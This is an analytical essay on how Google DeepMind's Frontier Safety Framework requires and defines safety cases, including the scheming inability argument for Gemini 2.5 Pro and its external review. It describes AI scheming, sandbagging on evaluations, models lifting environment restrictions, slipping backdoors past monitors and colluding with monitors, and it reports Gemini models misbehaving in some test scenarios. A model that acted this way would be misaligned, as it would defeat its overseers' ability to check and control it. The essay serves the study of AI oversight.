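# Safety cases in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

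## What a safety case is, and the February 2025 framework that required one

A safety case is a structured, assessable argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system in a stated setting is acceptably low. Companies in the nuclear, aviation, rail and defence industries have written them for decades. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, brought the idea into its Frontier Safety Framework, a published set of protocols for severe risks from its most capable AI models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, lists four versions: 1.0 in May 2024, 2.0 in February 2025, 3.0 in September 2025 and 3.1 in April 2026. Version 2.0 was the first to tie a safety case to specific models. Once a model reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds for misuse, the company cannot release it generally until an internal body finds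 the safety case adequate.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the top-level claim that the system is safe enough by some stated measure. Arguments explain why the claim holds, and evidence such as test results supports the arguments. The scope specifies the setting in which the case applies, including who can use the system and which safeguards are running. In the paper's sketch for an imaginary AI system, risk is unacceptable if the system has a one in ten million chance or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The number is only an illustration, but a reviewer could hold a developer to an objective of that kind. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise.

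In Britain, the safety case first became a formal instrument in 1965, in the nuclear industry, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Site licences under that year's Nuclear Installations Act require operators to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to review it periodically, according to the current guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had traditionally meant following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system, and safety cases spread as the alternative. Buhl and colleagues note complaints that safety cases create false assurance, and concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners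 think they do. Paperwork is also a persistent problem. ONR merged two of its guides into one, partly to get operators back to writing "practical, operational documents" (*Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026).

AI companies more often publish a model card, a document that describes a model's training, test results and limits. A model card may argue that the model is safe, but it doesn't have to. In an invented example, a company gives a model 50 hacking exercises, and the model solves 6. The model card reads: "The model solved 6 of 50 exercises. Its predecessor solved 4." A safety case might use the same result to argue: "This model, offered through a monitored paid service, does not make attacks on well-defended companies much cheaper. Specialists who carry out such attacks for clients say that every such attack includes a step at least as hard as our 20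 hardest exercises. The model solved none of those 20, although testers gave it standard hacking tools and 100 attempts at each. This conclusion no longer holds if we train the model further."

The test result is the same in both, but the second version gives a critic something specific to dispute. A critic could object, for example, that attackers might do the hard step themselves and use the model for the rest. According to *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which the British government's AI Security Institute published in November 2024, one advantage of writing the argument out is that people can find the exact point on which they disagree.

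### Thresholds and early warnings

Google promises a safety case only when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL), a level of capability at which, without mitigations, it may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company sets each CCL by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and working out the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. Version 2.0 has misuse CCLs in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; and machine-learning research, where a model could speed up AI progress to a destabilising rate. One of the cyber CCLs in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) covers a model that "can be used to significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks", cutting their cost at least tenfold compared with the AI tools of 2024.

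Safeguards take time to build, so the company wants notice before a model gets that far. It runs early warning evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities, to judge how close a model is to a CCL. Each has an alert threshold below the CCL, set so that a model should cross it before it could reach the CCL between two rounds of testing. In Version 1.0, the company aimed to test at every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a single measure that combines model size, data, computing power and algorithmic progress, and after every three months of fine-tuning. It planned to design the tests so that a model would pass them while still at least one such interval away from the CCL.

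A model that crosses an alert threshold triggers a response plan. Staff, with outside experts where needed, assess how close the model is to the CCL and what risk it poses. If available safeguards look insufficient, the plan may include pausing release or further development. A safety case is not required at this stage, because the process that includes one applies only to models "reaching a CCL". Google itself decides whether a model has reached a CCL, so it does not have to write a safety case for a model it judges to be just below that level.

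### The safety case in version 1.0

The term "safety case" appeared before 2025. In a footnote to version 2.0, Google DeepMind traces its process to "Deployment Level 2" in version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. That level comes from a table of deployment mitigations, which are safeguards against harmful use of a model in service. Level 0 is the status quo of safety training and general filters. Level 1 adds safeguards against the particular dangerous capability and periodic red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Level 3 means near-certainty that nobody can access the capability, which the company called an open research problem.

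Level 2 was titled "Safety case with red team validation". The company would use a safety case to set a target for how robust the safeguards must be, given the capability and how it planned to release the model. The aim was to keep incidents below a number fixed in advance. The company would then apply safeguards similar to those of Level 1 and release the model only after showing that they met the target. Level 2 also included some protection against misuse by insiders, such as automated monitoring and logging of large internal deployments.

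Version 1.0 did not require any particular model to meet Level 2. It listed seven CCLs and four deployment levels but did not link them, so a model could have reached every CCL without Google DeepMind having to produce a safety case. Google DeepMind planned to later "develop mitigation plans that map the CCLs to the security and deployment levels".

Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, pointed out that the framework often used the word "aim" but never "commit", and argued that it was too imprecise to commit to because it did not make particular safeguards depend on particular test results. Stein-Perlman also found it unclear whether "deployment" included Google's internal use of a model. Much of the danger could lie there, Stein-Perlman thought, because a company that uses AI to develop AI might be the first place where a model schemes or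 escapes. Rohin Shah, one of the framework's developers, replied that "deployment" meant external deployment unless otherwise stated, and agreed that the safeguards dealt only with misuse. Shah said the company preferred to try out the framework for a while before making commitments.

Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) had been open about this when they announced version 1.0 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. They called the framework exploratory, described the risks as beyond the reach of the models of the day, and hoped to have it fully in place by early 2025. A few months later, in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) accepted that commentators had "accurately" found no commitments in it. They replied that the science was young and that what mattered was "whether the work is actually done"; the company had run and reported dangerous-capability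 tests on Gemini 1.5. That reply is fair for testing but weaker for safeguards, because outsiders had no stated standard to check that work against. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan also named the missing link between CCLs and mitigations as a priority for the next version.

### What version 2.0 settled

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, the week before an international AI summit in Paris. It added the missing link between misuse CCLs and mitigations. Each misuse CCL now had a recommended level of security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on a scale from the research organisation RAND. The graded deployment levels were replaced by a single process for deployment mitigations, centred on a safety case, that applied to every misuse CCL. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explained that the company thought all critical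 capabilities deserved this more thorough treatment.

Some of the commitments in version 2.0 are weaker than those in version 1.0. Under version 1.0, if a model reached the warning line before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. In version 2.0, the response plan "may involve" a hold. The company also dropped the testing interval of six times the compute or three months, and now intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". Google DeepMind gave no reason in the document. Its general counsel, Tom Lue, told Semafor in *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) that models were gaining a new type of capability from computation at the time of use, so evaluations had to evolve. This may partly explain why the company dropped a measure based on effective compute. Version 2.0 also added an escape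 clause, under which the company's adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that version 2.0 "substantially strengthened" the framework, mainly by clarifying which safeguards each level of danger calls for. Both worked on that version, so this is the company's assessment of its own work, but a comparison of the two versions supports it on the link between capabilities and safeguards.

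The process has three steps. In the first, staff develop the safeguards and the safety case together. They develop measures against misuse of the capability, such as safety training, filters that detect misuse, and procedures for responding to it. They then assess how well these measures would work by testing them and studying how an attacker would attempt misuse. The assessment takes the form of a safety case that covers, among other things, the likelihood and consequences of misuse. If the argument is weak, they improve the safeguards.

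"The appropriate corporate governance body" then reviews the safety case, and the model may go to general release only if that body finds the case adequate for each CCL the model has reached. Google DeepMind does not specify which body this is, although it names three internal councils as examples of those that approve response plans. Buhl and colleagues say the reviewer is typically an independent third party but may be internal. Version 2.0 does not require Google to show the safety case to anyone outside the company. If a model that has reached a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to inform the appropriate government authorities. The framework's list of what it may then share includes evaluation results and mitigation plans but does not mention safety cases.

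After release, the company updates the safety case based on further red-teaming and changes in its understanding of the threats, and may change the safeguards too. This partly answers an objection that Feakins and colleagues raise against AI safety cases in general. In older industries, a safety case begins with the design of a system and ends when the operator takes it out of service, whereas AI developers tend to write theirs after building the model, to justify releasing it. But Version 2.0 covers only the later part of a model's life, so decisions about what to train, and on which data, fall outside the process.

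Google DeepMind defines a safety case as an assessable argument for how the developer has reduced the severe risks associated with a model's CCLs to an "appropriate" level. The blog post published the same day uses "acceptable" instead. Neither text specifies the level or who should set it. Version 2.0 is looser on this point than the Deployment Level 2 it came from, which used the safety case to set a limit on incidents before anyone judged the safeguards. Version 2.0 drops that limit and treats the safety case itself as the judgement. The definition also omits the stated setting, which is one of the four parts of a safety case in Buhl and colleagues' paper, even though the company cites that paper as one of two sources for the definition.

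The other is the AI Security Institute's template, which fits the misuse process awkwardly. It is a template for arguing that a model is safe because it lacks the capabilities needed to cause the harm, which is called an inability argument. The writer splits the total risk of cyberattack into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target, and argues that only the easiest need testing, because a model that fails at those will very likely fail at harder ones. The writer then chooses test tasks to represent each scenario and explains why the results are trustworthy, for example by showing that the model did not underperform on purpose. But Google asks for a safety case on misuse only once a model has reached the CCL, when it can hardly argue that the model lacks the capability, so the case has to rest mainly on safeguards. The AI Security Institute warns that confidence in an inability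 argument should fall as test results approach the level considered dangerous, and that more capable models will also need arguments about safeguards.

The requirement in the second step applies only before "general availability", which a footnote defines as public deployment for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses. This definition excludes limited releases to selected customers, public previews that the company does not intend for production use, and all use within Google. Stein-Perlman had worried about the exclusion of internal use, which Google narrowed in version 3.0 by extending the reviews to large-scale internal rollouts, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

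### Safety cases for models that might deceive

Version 2.0 covers misuse by people and, in an exploratory section, what Google DeepMind calls deceptive alignment, the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control over them. The company expressed no opinion on how likely this was, but set two CCLs for the risk. A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 when it can work out enough about its own situation, and get around basic oversight well enough, that the company cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. It reaches Level 2 when the company cannot rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

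Safety cases appear in a passage that begins "Looking forward". The company expected its approach to become similar to the process for misuse, and wrote that AI developers "should" produce a safety case for each such risk. This is advice to the industry, which names no review body and does not bar developers from releasing a model without a safety case. The standard is strict, however, because the case must show that the risk is low enough "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control". A developer therefore cannot rely on evidence that the model seems well-behaved.

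That leaves two arguments. The first, inability, is that the model has not reached the threshold, so it could not substantially undermine human control if it tried. The institute's template suits this purpose much better than it suits misuse, and Google DeepMind later worked out an argument of this type in detail for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second is that an automated monitor, which the developer has tested against deliberate attempts to get past it, would catch the model's malicious behaviour. Once neither argument holds, the model counts as having reached Level 2. The company had no mitigation for that level, whose entry in the table reads "Future work".

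## Google DeepMind's research on safety cases and its argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Two months after version 2.0 of the framework, researchers at Google DeepMind explained how a developer might build the arguments it asks for. Their paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), sets out a research agenda for preventing severe harm from AI systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The framework later cites the paper's chapters on misuse and misalignment, both of which discuss safety cases.

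For misuse, Shah and colleagues want a safety case to justify a deployment by showing that the risk is tolerably low. They take their definition from a British Ministry of Defence standard, which limits the claim to a given application in a given environment. Version 2.0 and the paper's own chapter on misalignment do not include this limit.

### Safety cases for misuse and misalignment

While a model is too weak to help anyone cause severe harm through misuse, the developer can use test results to make an inability argument. The test tasks are stand-ins, because nobody can ethically check whether an amateur with an AI model can build a bioweapon. The developer also has to bring out the model's full ability, since a determined attacker would. Shah and colleagues cite two researchers who improved results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, partly by letting the model use tools and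 reason in steps. They consider it an open question how much of this effort is enough.

Once a model has the capability, the developer must base its safety case on safeguards instead. These include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, restricting who has access, and protecting the weights from theft. The evidence that safeguards work comes from red teams. A real attacker may put in far more effort than a red team can, so Shah and colleagues would compensate by giving the red team full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them to attack. They would also keep the red team separate from the staff who built the safeguards.

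Red-teaming can already measure how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, but Shah and colleagues write that "more research is needed to relate that to overall risk". This gap matters for the framework because its misuse safety cases rest mainly on safeguards, and the review body has to judge overall risk.

Shah and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean that an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. They consider inability arguments for misalignment appropriate for the models of the time but warn that this may soon change. A developer can reuse much of its work on misuse. For example, if a model is too weak at hacking to help a skilled attacker, it probably can't do severe damage by hacking on its own. The developer can also test for the capabilities a model would need to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue aims its developer did not intend, instead of designing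 a test for every route to harm. But models will probably pass tests of scheming ability before they can cause severe harm, so developers will eventually need tests of specific harms as well.

A model with hidden aims might also deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Shah and colleagues recommend comparing several ways of drawing out a model's ability and looking for results that break the trend across models. They expect supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good performance, to be much harder for it to resist than reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model can avoid improving by never trying the behaviour that would earn a reward.

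When a model can both hide its aims and cause harm, the developer needs what Shah and colleagues call a control argument. Version 2.0's argument from monitoring is an example. The monitor has to check everything the model outputs. To test the monitor, a red team takes charge of the model and tries to get harmful actions past it, for instance by hiding a backdoor in code. If the monitor is itself an AI model, it might collude with the model it monitors. One remedy is to use only weaker models that the developer has reason to trust as monitors.

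Shah and colleagues say that every other kind of safety case for misalignment needs substantial further research. A developer might one day argue that a model is safe because it behaves well in realistic traps, but a model may misbehave only in situations that nobody thought to test. Arguments based on the incentives in training have a similar problem, because a model may behave differently in unfamiliar conditions. They consider the field far from being able to make a case based on understanding a model's internal workings, and formal proofs of a model's behaviour are feasible only for small networks.

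They also concede that safety cases in general have a drawback, because some measures reduce risk without producing evidence a reviewer can assess. One example is a training method that removes a model's incentive to game its rewards in ways its overseers would miss. The method helps most where nobody would have noticed the problem, so its benefit is hard to demonstrate.

### The scheming inability argument

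*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, published in May 2025 by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes an inability argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the company's most capable model. The argument is the company's only detailed public example of a safety case. It depends on the two abilities behind Instrumental Reasoning Level 1: situational awareness, which lets a model work out and use facts about its own deployment, and stealth, which lets it get around oversight. To plant a flaw in the company's software, for example, a model would need to know where its code was going and who would check it, and then get the flaw past those checks.

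An external review by Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, lays out the logic, which comes down to three steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

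The conclusion follows from the premises. If both capabilities are necessary, a model that lacks either one is safe in this respect, so the argument can still hold if a model becomes very good at only one of them.

Phuong and colleagues support the first premise by appealing to expert consensus on situational awareness. For stealth, they compare the model to an employee. They argue that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under comparable oversight would have to be as skilled as those people.

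The second premise rests on five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. In the stealth tests, the model has to achieve a devious objective without raising suspicion, and the testers compare its score with those of people doing the same task. Most of the situational-awareness tests require the model to notice that something in its environment is restricting it and lift the restriction so that it can finish a job.

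According to the company's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the 11 situational-awareness tests. It had 50 attempts at each, with software that helped it plan and reflect. It succeeded about 44% and 35% of the time on two of the stealth tests, similar to human performance, and had low success rates on the other three. It never succeeded on eight of the situational-awareness tests, and its best rate on the remaining three was 42%.

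The technical report gives no exact pass mark. For situational awareness, one success in 50 attempts cannot have been enough, because the model succeeded at least once on three tests but got credit for only two. In the company's cybersecurity tests, one success in 10 to 50 attempts counted as solving the challenge. That rule is more cautious and arguably suits an inability argument better, since a model that succeeds once has shown that it can do the task. Phuong and colleagues called their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and advised readers to take the human baselines "with a pinch of salt", as quoted by Barrett and colleagues.

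Because Gemini 2.5 Pro had near-human results on two of the stealth tests, the argument relies mostly on the model's limited situational awareness. The technical report also attributes the low risk of severe harm to this limitation. It describes tests by an unnamed outside group, which found that the model's scheming ability was similar to that of other models and not sufficient for catastrophic harm.

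The company ran its own tests on a preview version from March 2025 and applied the result to versions up to 17 June. This was within the argument's limits, since Phuong and colleagues expected it to hold for immediate successors over about four months.

### What the external reviewers found

Barrett and colleagues published their review in April 2026. Six people worked on it for about a day a week over three months, roughly four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers search every part of a safety case for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt it. A case succeeds only if no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of the review, helped develop the method. The team had backgrounds in safety assurance, AI governance and machine learning, but some had never worked on a safety case.

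The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind. Phuong clarified the main claim before they started, and the company could comment on a draft near the end. The published review does not include a reply from Phuong and colleagues.

Barrett and colleagues praised the argument for making a clear claim that avoids the harder problem of proving a model aligned. They called the tests thoughtful and commended Google DeepMind for releasing them openly. They found the argument "unusually explicit" about its structure and possible weaknesses compared with most public safety justifications for AI models. They noted that Google DeepMind had already raised ten of the 20 defeaters in their appendix.

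Several of the reviewers' objections concern the argument's scope. Phuong and colleagues do not define "severe harm". Shah and colleagues had described it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers answer that, until society decides, the developer has to say what scale of harm its safety case rules out. For their own analysis, they used a threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

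The argument applies to "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome, so a model used across the company would have many more ways to cause harm.

They also found it unclear whether the claim concerned the model alone or the model together with its tools, memory and monitors. They say the tests mainly examine the model in isolation. This is a little unfair, because the testers did give it planning software and tools. But the tests do not reproduce the access a model might have inside Google, or what it could learn over many sessions, and these could make up for abilities it lacks. If an employee gave a model sensitive security documents or excessive permissions, for example, it would need less situational awareness to do damage.

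The reviewers found little evidence for the first premise, that severe harm requires situational awareness. They checked the two works that Phuong and colleagues cite for it and concluded that the literature supports only the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety. One of the two works also discusses alignment failures that do not require situational awareness.

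The reviewers were more critical of the comparison with employees. Phuong and colleagues label the evidence for it "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion, and they call the comparison an intuitive analogy. Phuong and colleagues had themselves listed reasons it might fail: AI agents may act faster than people, have more opportunities to cause harm, and receive weaker oversight because strong oversight is expensive.

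### Whether accidents refute the argument

Barrett and colleagues offer two accidents as counterexamples to the first premise. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. The reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in Britain alone, although the headline of the article they cite says "up to £2.3bn". On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after deploying faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. Neither accident required any skill at deception. The reviewers conclude that people under ordinary oversight can cause severe harm, so a misaligned model might not need top human-level stealth to do the same.

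Knight Capital does not meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, because its losses were less than half of their $1 billion threshold. The CrowdStrike outage does meet it, but it is debatable whether the outage significantly harmed humanity, which is the standard Shah and colleagues use.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody at either company was trying to cause harm. Shah and colleagues classify harm that an AI system causes unknowingly as a mistake, a separate risk that they expect standard safety engineering to handle. Accidents also provide little evidence of how often overseers catch people who intend harm. A saboteur has to work out which change would do the damage and get it approved without anyone suspecting the motive.

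But the accidents show that a single damaging change can pass ordinary checks. A scheming model could submit a similar change and let it pass for an honest error. It would need some stealth, though probably not as much as the most skilled humans have. The accidents therefore weaken the claim about how much stealth scheming requires, though they don't refute the claim that it requires some.

They are a stronger objection to the argument as Phuong and colleagues worded it. One of its supporting claims is that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", with no mention of intent. If the CrowdStrike losses count as severe, that claim is false. The main claim is also broad: the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned". The paper, however, mostly discusses harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that the broad wording was intentional,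 and that it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If the argument depends on that assumption, oversight's failures to prevent accidents are relevant.

The reviewers' appendix briefly mentions a better test of the premise, the case of a trader at the French bank Société Générale who deliberately concealed unauthorised positions that cost the bank billions of euros. The reviewers say that this did not require top human-level covert behaviour, but they do not analyse the case. A defender of the argument could reply that the trader was the kind of unusually skilled insider that Phuong and colleagues had in mind.

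### How much the tests prove

Barrett and colleagues graded the evidence for the second premise on a five-category scale, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show the abilities that the tests measure, but only weak confirmation that it lacks the stealth or situational awareness that would matter in real use. Nine of the 11 situational-awareness tests require the same insight, that the model must change a configuration file, so they count the 11 as about three distinct tests. They think that only two of the five stealth tests provide meaningful support, and that two others are weak evidence against the claim.

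Phuong and colleagues acknowledged that sandbagging could distort the results, but according to the reviewers they took no measures against it. Shah and colleagues had recommended such measures only a month earlier. Without them, the argument is partly circular, because a model needs some situational awareness to know when to underperform, and a model that had this capability could use it to fail the tests designed to detect it.

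Later experiments give some reason to take this seriously. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models sometimes correctly recognise that a scenario is a test, and that they typically behave more safely when they do. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% with a more adversarial automated tester. An inability argument is meant to hold however often a model misbehaves, but these rates matter more as models become capable enough for the argument to fail.

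Barrett and colleagues also apply a standard that probably no AI developer could meet today. They say safety engineers typically have to show that a system that could cause severe harm has around a one in a billion probability of failure, and that testing the system's behaviour from the outside cannot establish this. They accept that the shortcomings they found reflect the state of the field and are not unique to Google DeepMind.

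### The release of Gemini 2.5

How serious these objections are depends on what Google used the argument for. The reviewers judged it as though it supported a decision to deploy Gemini 2.5. But they reported that it was unclear, even after reading the framework and the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, whether the company had used it for that purpose or had intended it only as exploratory research. The model card cites the argument. But version 3.0 of the framework, published in September 2025, still described the misalignment CCLs as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and set no explicit criteria for how much of this risk Google DeepMind would accept.

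The test results themselves probably did inform the release. In its technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, the company says that it runs assurance evaluations to inform release decisions. In the same chapter, it concludes from the stealth and situational-awareness scores that the model had not reached Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, but it does not mention a safety case. Phuong and colleagues' argument also covers only internal deployment. They suggested that it could extend further but, according to Barrett and colleagues, did not examine how a public release would differ.

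## What versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the framework changed

Google DeepMind rewrote the safety-case requirement twice in the 14 months after version 2.0. Version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, extended it to more releases and, for the first time, to some uses of a model inside Google. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, made the safety case a supplement to a broader document, the residual risk assessment. It also added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. Version 3.1 was still the latest version on Google's announcement page in July 2026.

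| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a safety case | Reaching a misuse CCL, a group that included machine-learning R&D | Reaching a misuse CCL or a machine-learning R&D CCL | As in 3.0; a TCL triggers only a residual risk assessment |
| Which deployments need one | General availability | External deployments; for machine-learning R&D CCLs, also large-scale internal ones | External deployments; for machine-learning R&D CCLs, also high-risk internal ones |
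| Who reviews it | "The appropriate corporate governance body" | "The appropriate governance function" | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Standard of acceptable risk | Severe risks reduced to an "appropriate" level | Increase in likelihood of severe harm reduced to an "acceptable" level | Increase in likelihood of harm from the proposed deployment reduced to an "acceptable" level |

None of the three versions puts a number on the acceptable level or names the body that reviews the safety case.

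### More releases and some internal use

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind replaced "general availability" with "external deployments", which the glossary of version 3.1 defines as releases to entities outside Google. The rule therefore covered previews and limited releases, which version 2.0 had exempted.

Version 3.0 also moved machine-learning R&D from the misuse category into its own. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that models able to speed up AI research bring a risk of misalignment as well as misuse, partly because companies will probably build them into their own development work. For these CCLs, Google must review a safety case before a large-scale internal deployment too. Internal use of a model that has reached only a misuse CCL remains exempt.

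The internal rule may take effect late. A model reaches the lower of the two machine-learning R&D CCLs when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has substantially sped up as a result. The wording in version 2.0 was "can or has been used", with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Under the new wording, Google could already be using a model widely in its research by the time the acceleration became visible and the model reached the CCL. The safety case should come before that internal deployment. An alert threshold might give earlier warning, and Google can base it on its own research progress as well as on test scores. The higher CCL still depends on whether a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

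The misuse thresholds changed as well. Version 2.0 had two cyber CCLs, one of which required a tenfold cut in the cost of serious attacks. Version 3.0 has one, for models that give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Flynn and colleagues say that the company sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. The new wording ties the threshold more closely to harm, but it gives no figure and doesn't define "severe", so outsiders have less basis for judging whether a model has crossed it. Version 3.0 also added an exploratory CCL for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.

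Google DeepMind also dropped version 2.0's escape clause, which depended on what other companies do. It still argues that some safeguards protect society only if the whole industry adopts them, and a safety case may take that argument into account.

### The comparison with rival models

Version 2.0 gave only the likelihood and consequences of misuse as examples of what a safety case should consider. For misuse, version 3.0 adds how much the safeguards reduce the risk, the chance that someone gets around them, the scale of the release, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. Staff may also consider other companies' public models. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing its own model is less likely to add much risk if another company's public model has reached the same CCL and has less effective safeguards.

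This is reasonable for a single release at a single moment. Suppose a rival already offers a model that helps with serious cyberattacks and refuses few requests. A criminal who wants such help will probably use that model, so Google would protect few people by withholding a better-guarded one. Strict safeguards also hinder legitimate users, such as security researchers whose requests the model refuses, and they add little safety if attackers can easily use another model.

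The reasoning is much weaker if every company adopts it. Each can cite the others' weak safeguards to justify its own, and none has a reason to strengthen its safeguards first. Several releases could each add a small risk to a total that nobody has judged acceptable. The comparison can also go out of date, because the rival may fix its safeguards or withdraw its model, leaving Google's as the easiest to misuse. Google also has to judge the rival's safeguards from outside, with less information than it has about its own.

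The factor cannot remove the need for a safety case, because Google decides whether a model has reached a misuse CCL by comparing it with a baseline without generative AI. Google considers rival models only when judging whether the risk is acceptable. The factor is also absent from the list for machine-learning R&D, where staff consider the model's own tendency to misbehave instead. But neither version 3.0 nor version 3.1 requires the company to name the rival model in the safety case, or to reopen the case if that model becomes safer, so Google could keep relying on the comparison after the facts that justified it have changed.

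Google DeepMind applies similar reasoning to the security of model weights, and it loosened the criteria in version 3.0. In version 2.0, it said it might adjust its recommended security level if a model was no more capable than widely available models "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3.0 drops that condition about severe risks and requires only that the models used for comparison have weaker security.

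### Two deletions

Versions 3.0 and 3.1 still call for a response plan but no longer say that a governance body must approve it. They also no longer name the three internal councils that version 2.0 gave as examples of approving bodies. One of these, the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, was also to review periodically how the company implemented the framework. Removing the names is a smaller loss than removing the approval requirement, and it has limited bearing on safety cases because Google DeepMind never said that the councils reviewed them.

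The company also removed the sentence acknowledging, if only weakly, that a response plan might put deployment or development on hold. The deletion changes little for releases once a model has reached a CCL, because Google still cannot release the model externally until the review succeeds. It matters more for development, because both later versions require deployment mitigations only for deployment, "not further development". The remaining condition for developing a model past a CCL is adequate security for its weights, and Google can meet it by judging its existing security sufficient.

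### The safety case becomes a supplement

In version 3.0, the assessment of a model's safeguards "takes the form of a safety case". In version 3.1, it is a residual risk assessment, which evaluates the risk that remains after all planned mitigations are in place. Google carries one out for any model that reaches a TCL or a CCL, and adds a safety case only at a CCL. Reviewers, who previously decided whether the safety case was adequate, now decide whether the residual risk is acceptable, "including a safety case where a CCL has been reached".

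How much this matters depends on how Google DeepMind interprets that phrase. If reviewers must still find the safety case convincing, the change mostly affects the order of the steps. If the safety case is one input among several, reviewers could accept the risk despite a weak argument. Google DeepMind doesn't say which it means, and it lists much the same considerations for safety cases and residual risk assessments. By its definition, however, only the safety case has to be an assessable argument. A residual risk assessment could be a list of considerations followed by a conclusion, which would be harder to challenge.

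Version 2.0 cited two sources for its definition of a safety case. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 replace them with Phuong and colleagues' paper on Gemini 2.5 Pro. This doesn't help clarify the definition, because the paper makes an inability argument, whereas the framework requires a safety case when a model has reached a dangerous capability level.

Some of the other edits make the framework stricter. Version 3.0 introduced its conditions for accepting risk with the words "for example", and version 3.1 removes them, so the conditions now read as requirements. Other edits give Google more discretion. Under version 3.0, Google reassessed a new version of a model if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Version 3.1 requires this only if Google also believes that the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google also promised in version 3.0 to update the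 framework at least once a year, but it now promises only to review it.

Version 3.1 also lets Google skip the capability assessment before a low-risk external deployment, such as a release to a small number of trusted testers. The governance function must first decide that the risk of the release would be acceptable even if the model had reached a TCL or CCL. This condition is sensible because a small, supervised release may be safe whatever the assessment would have found. According to a footnote, the decision includes a safety case "where a CCL has been reached", but without the assessment Google may not know whether the model has reached one. The cautious solution would be to write the safety case as though the model had reached a CCL.

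The internal-deployment rule for machine-learning R&D CCLs now covers "high-risk" deployments instead of large-scale ones. The glossary defines these as uses that could enable severe threats, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating machine-learning R&D. The new test is better at catching dangerous uses. Ten engineers who let a model rewrite the company's access controls could create more danger than thousands of employees who use it to summarise meetings, and a rule based on scale might have missed the engineers. But scale is easier to establish than risk, and Google decides which uses count as high-risk.

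### Misalignment moves to a lower threshold

Version 3.0 kept the two Instrumental Reasoning CCLs as illustrations but removed the advice to write a safety case for each such risk. Version 3.1 turned Level 1 into the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, with almost the same wording, and dropped Level 2, which covered models that can get around monitoring.

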